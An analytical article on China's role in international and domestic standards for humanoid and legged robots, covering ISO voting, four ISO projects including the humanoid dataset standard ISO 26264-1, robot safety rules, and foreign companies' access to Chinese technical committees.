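Each participating member has one vote. Under ISO's rules, a new project needs the support of two thirds of those voting, and in a committee of this size at least five members must supply experts. The full draft later needs a two-thirds majority again, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. If all 33 members voted and no other country did, nine votes against would stop it.

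China therefore can't impose a domestic text, even though more than half of the world's humanoid models are Chinese by MIIT's count, as Xinhua reported. It can influence the result by supplying the first draft and the experts who revise it. Chinese experts have plenty of practice at this, since China leads the drafting of 78 international AI standards, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *China Leads the Drafting of 78 International AI Standards* (我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准, 2026), though that total covers AI as a whole.

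Other countries form their positions at home first. When the humanoid dataset project was still a proposal, the Manufacturing Technologies Association (MTA), a British trade body, invited comments until 3 December 2025. The comments went to the national robotics committee, which decides how Britain responds. Germany also has an expert group that follows the project.

SAMR and SAC can also adopt an ISO standard as a national one. They had nothing to adopt for the new national standard on decision and planning because no comparable foreign standard existed, according to the standard's public notes, as reported by Beijing Daily. China could now offer its text to ISO as a starting point, and the other members could rewrite it.

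At least four ISO projects concern humanoids or other robots with legs:

| Project | Subject | ISO group | Last reported stage | Reported Chinese role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 18646-5 | Movement of legged robots | TC 299/WG 4 | Published by 1 September 2026 | Led the drafting |
| ISO 26264-1 | Humanoid robot datasets | TC 299/WG 16 | Committee draft, June 2026 | Convenor and project leader |
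| ISO 25785-1 | Safety of industrial robots that balance actively | TC 299/WG 12 | Committee draft, June 2026 | None reported |
| ISO 26503 | Design of humanoid agents modelled on living things | TC 266 | Registered project, June 2026 | None reported |

The last of these will offer general design principles without detailed requirements, according to ISO's *Design guidelines for biomimetic humanoid agent*.

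### The dataset project

ISO 26264-1 would set general requirements for the datasets that developers use to train, select and test the AI models in humanoids. It would cover datasets from planning to decommissioning, along with their quality, security and privacy. ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets* includes humanoids on wheels as well as legs, while MIIT's draft guideline of August left open whether wheeled robots were included.

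The project began on 9 January 2026, according to *Humanoid robot datasets*, a page from the German standards body DIN. ISO sent the committee draft to members for comment on 30 June. Such consultations normally last two to four months, so the project may have advanced since. It still needs the national bodies' main vote before publication.

Neither DIN nor ISO names the country that proposed the project. It was most likely China, because the proposer normally nominates the project leader, who in this case is Xiugong Qin of RIAMB. Xuan Wu, also of RIAMB, convenes WG 16, the working group in charge. Qin and Wu wrote *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) with five others, four of whom work at the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Society (AIRS). The paper sets out the technical case for the project.

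One of the four, AIRS's executive vice president Ning Ding, also belongs to WG 16. MIIT's humanoid committee has a member called Ding Ning, the same name in Chinese order. They could be the same person, but different Chinese characters can produce the same spelling, and Ding's biography in the paper mentions the ISO group but not the committee. If they are different people, the paper shows no personal link between the two bodies.

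### Why a recording needs its surroundings

Liu and colleagues argue that a robot's data, unlike a photograph or a sentence, does not make sense by itself. They argue that the useful unit is an "embodied episode", which consists of a particular robot body, the task it attempts, the place and the result.

If a company shares the joint angles from its humanoid's attempt to open a drawer, another developer can do little with them without knowing the length of the arm, the position of the drawer, the force on the handle and whether the drawer opened. The same angles on a robot with a longer arm might push the hand through the front of the cabinet.

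The parts of the recording must also match in time and space, which the paper calls physical coherence. It cites work on systems that detect objects with a camera and a laser scanner. At 5 metres a second, the two sensors' clocks can differ by up to 273 milliseconds before the error becomes too large, but at 40 metres a second the limit is 34 milliseconds. Both limits correspond to about 1.4 metres of movement. A robot hand has a much smaller tolerance. If it moves at 1 metre a second and must meet a handle to within a centimetre, a timing error of 10 milliseconds is enough to reach that limit.

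Differences in sensor position cause similar trouble. A camera in the head, a camera on the wrist and a force sensor in the foot each measure from a different point, so to combine the readings, a developer needs to know where each sensor was and how its maker calibrated it.

Liu and colleagues then argue that the field's problem is less a shortage of data than data that can't be usefully combined. A thousand more recordings of one robot in one room do little for general ability. Recordings from many robots help only if each laboratory writes down assumptions it normally leaves unstated, such as which point on the gripper is used to measure the gripper's position.

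Their remedy is a "dataset passport" made of three records. The first describes the episode's robot, scene, task, actions and outcome. The second gives the clocks, units, calibration and coordinate systems, so that later users can check them. The third covers the dataset's history, including its source, processing, known faults, access conditions and eventual retirement. The standard wouldn't prescribe a robot design, a learning method or one way of synchronising sensors.

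ISO 26264-1 would supply this common layer. The authors propose further parts for manipulation, locomotion, interaction with people, and cognition and decision-making. For example, a locomotion dataset would have to record slope, friction, foot contact and falls, while an interaction dataset would need speech, gaze, gestures and privacy-sensitive signals.

The argument about context is convincing, and the drawer problem is familiar to anyone who has tried to reuse another laboratory's recordings. There is less evidence that a standard would solve it. The timing figures come from mobile robots and vehicles, as the paper acknowledges, and it reports no experiment in which robots learned better from standardised data. One of its own examples, the research collection Open X-Embodiment, also weakens the case for a standard, because its makers combined over a million recordings from 22 kinds of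 robot without an ISO standard.

Cost is another difficulty. The paper cites an estimate from autonomous driving of about $180 for an hour of real-world data, against $2.20 for an hour of simulation. A full passport adds work to each real recording, though it may pay for itself if others reuse the data. The passport would also reveal much about how a robot is built, and ISO standards cannot force a company to share that with a competitor.

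### A published test for robots with legs

China has already led one ISO project to publication. CCTV, citing SAC, reported on 1 September 2026 that ISO had published the first international standard for legged robots, which include robot dogs and two-legged humanoids. The standard, ISO 18646-5, covers performance and test methods on stairs, slopes and obstacles.

CCTV says the standard also takes perception, interaction and decisions into account. The standard's title covers only locomotion, so these tests presumably concern how a robot finds its way through difficult ground, and would measure only a narrow part of its intelligence.

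The work took three years. DIN dates its start to 4 September 2023, before MIIT published its guiding opinions on humanoids. MIIT's committee, which didn't have to persuade other countries, finished its first sector standards much faster.

Qiao Bo, who convenes the ISO study group on legged robots, expects common tests to spare exporters from repeating trials in each market. Chinese organisations were using the methods before publication. The World Humanoid Robot Games drew on them for its scoring, and the China Robot certification scheme drew on them for test measures, according to Economic Daily's *Contributing a "Chinese Solution" to the Global Robot Industry* (为全球机器人产业贡献"中国方案", 2026).

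The newspaper also reports, as an achievement, that the project team has filed international patent applications on the core test techniques and equipment. Foreign laboratories will need a licence if the tests can't be run without the patented equipment. ISO asks patent holders to declare whether they will license such patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which limits the burden on laboratories, though they may still have to pay.

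### Safety for robots that can fall over

ISO 25785-1 applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. Most factory machines don't have this hazard. The robots covered may have two legs, four legs or wheels.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not apply to a humanoid in a shopping centre or care home, or to one that an operator steers entirely by remote control. A second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications.

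In *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (2025), a presentation for the US-based standards organisation ASTM, Prather explains that new work was needed because existing safety standards assume static, isolated machines. They overlook balance, the emotional influence of a machine that looks human, and people with no training in how to behave around it. ISO's project addresses balance, but because it covers only industrial sites, it leaves most of the other two issues for later.

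The British comment period on the proposal closed on 12 April 2025, according to the MTA, and ISO was consulting on a committee draft by June 2026. The dataset project went from proposal to committee draft in about seven months. It is easier to agree on how to describe data than on how a falling robot should protect the people near it.

ISO's public pages don't list the experts in WG 12, so China's part in the safety work is unclear. Suppliers can join, and Novanta, a US maker of robot components, takes part. It described the process in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026).

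The standard could matter to Chinese exporters whoever writes it. DIN reports that European bodies began the process of adopting it as a European standard in January 2026. If they adopt it, their members must publish it nationally and withdraw conflicting standards. The standard would remain voluntary, but following it would probably make it easier for manufacturers to satisfy European safety law.

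Other organisations have a smaller role. IEEE has liaison status with ISO/TC 299, so it can see documents and contribute but cannot vote. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO's counterpart for electrical technology, has a committee for robots in electricity generation and transmission. Any attempt to take MIIT's proposed substation standard abroad would probably involve that committee.

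### The Shanghai guidelines

China also has a project outside ISO, the Global Guidelines on Industrial Embodied Intelligence. Drafting began on 17 July 2026 at a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The guidelines are to cover perception, planning, groups of robots working together, interaction with people, functional safety and ethics, according to China Daily's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026).

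The article doesn't name a sponsor, drafting body or completion date for the guidelines. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, spoke at the forum and called for technical indicators that change as systems evolve, but his participation doesn't make the guidelines a UN document. Nothing in the article suggests a treaty or an ISO project either, so the guidelines will most likely be voluntary advice. "Global" refers to the readers the organisers hope to reach, and other governments haven't agreed to anything.

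### What foreign companies can do in China

China's Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, guarantees foreign-invested enterprises, meaning businesses established in China with foreign capital, equal participation in standard-setting. The implementing regulations apply this to national, sector, local and group standards. These companies may propose projects, comment on drafts and help write them. A German parts maker that only exports to China can't rely on the guarantee.

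The law doesn't guarantee anyone a committee seat. SESEC notes that all the companies on the humanoid committee are Chinese-owned, but doesn't report whether any foreign company applied or MIIT turned one down. Some foreign makers may have had little interest in a Chinese committee on humanoids. Suppliers such as Schaeffler and Nvidia, whose parts and chips Chinese robots use, had more reason to want a seat.

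Without one, a company can try to join a working group or a drafting team. Tianyi Digital Life did so, but it belongs to a Chinese state-owned company, so it is a weak precedent for a foreign one. The surest route is public comment, but the comment period is usually 30 days, and in that time a foreign company may need to translate the Chinese draft, send it to engineers at headquarters and test a product against it.

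Other Chinese bodies have been more open. In 2016 the national cybersecurity committee, TC260, let Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM take part in drafting. CESI, one of the institutes on the humanoid committee, hosts TC260's secretariat and so has experience of working with foreign members. In the humanoid field, the University of Bamberg took part in the Wuhan launch and TÜV Rheinland works with Hangzhou's consortium, but neither makes robots that compete with Chinese ones.

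The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China and the US-China Business Council have long complained that foreign companies struggle to join technical committees or sit on them without a vote. These complaints predate the humanoid committee. The Chinese government has responded by renewing its promise, and in August 2023 the State Council pledged foreign companies equal participation in technical committees and drafting. The humanoid committee's company membership, chosen two years later, is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that pledge, but it doesn't prove a breach.

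Foreign companies can influence China's humanoid robot standards indirectly through ISO. If SAMR and SAC adopted ISO 26264-1 as a recommended national standard, MIIT would have to withdraw any corresponding sector standard, possibly including SJ/T 12354—2026 on training data. Foreign experts with no vote on the humanoid committee would then have helped write the text that replaced the committee's work.
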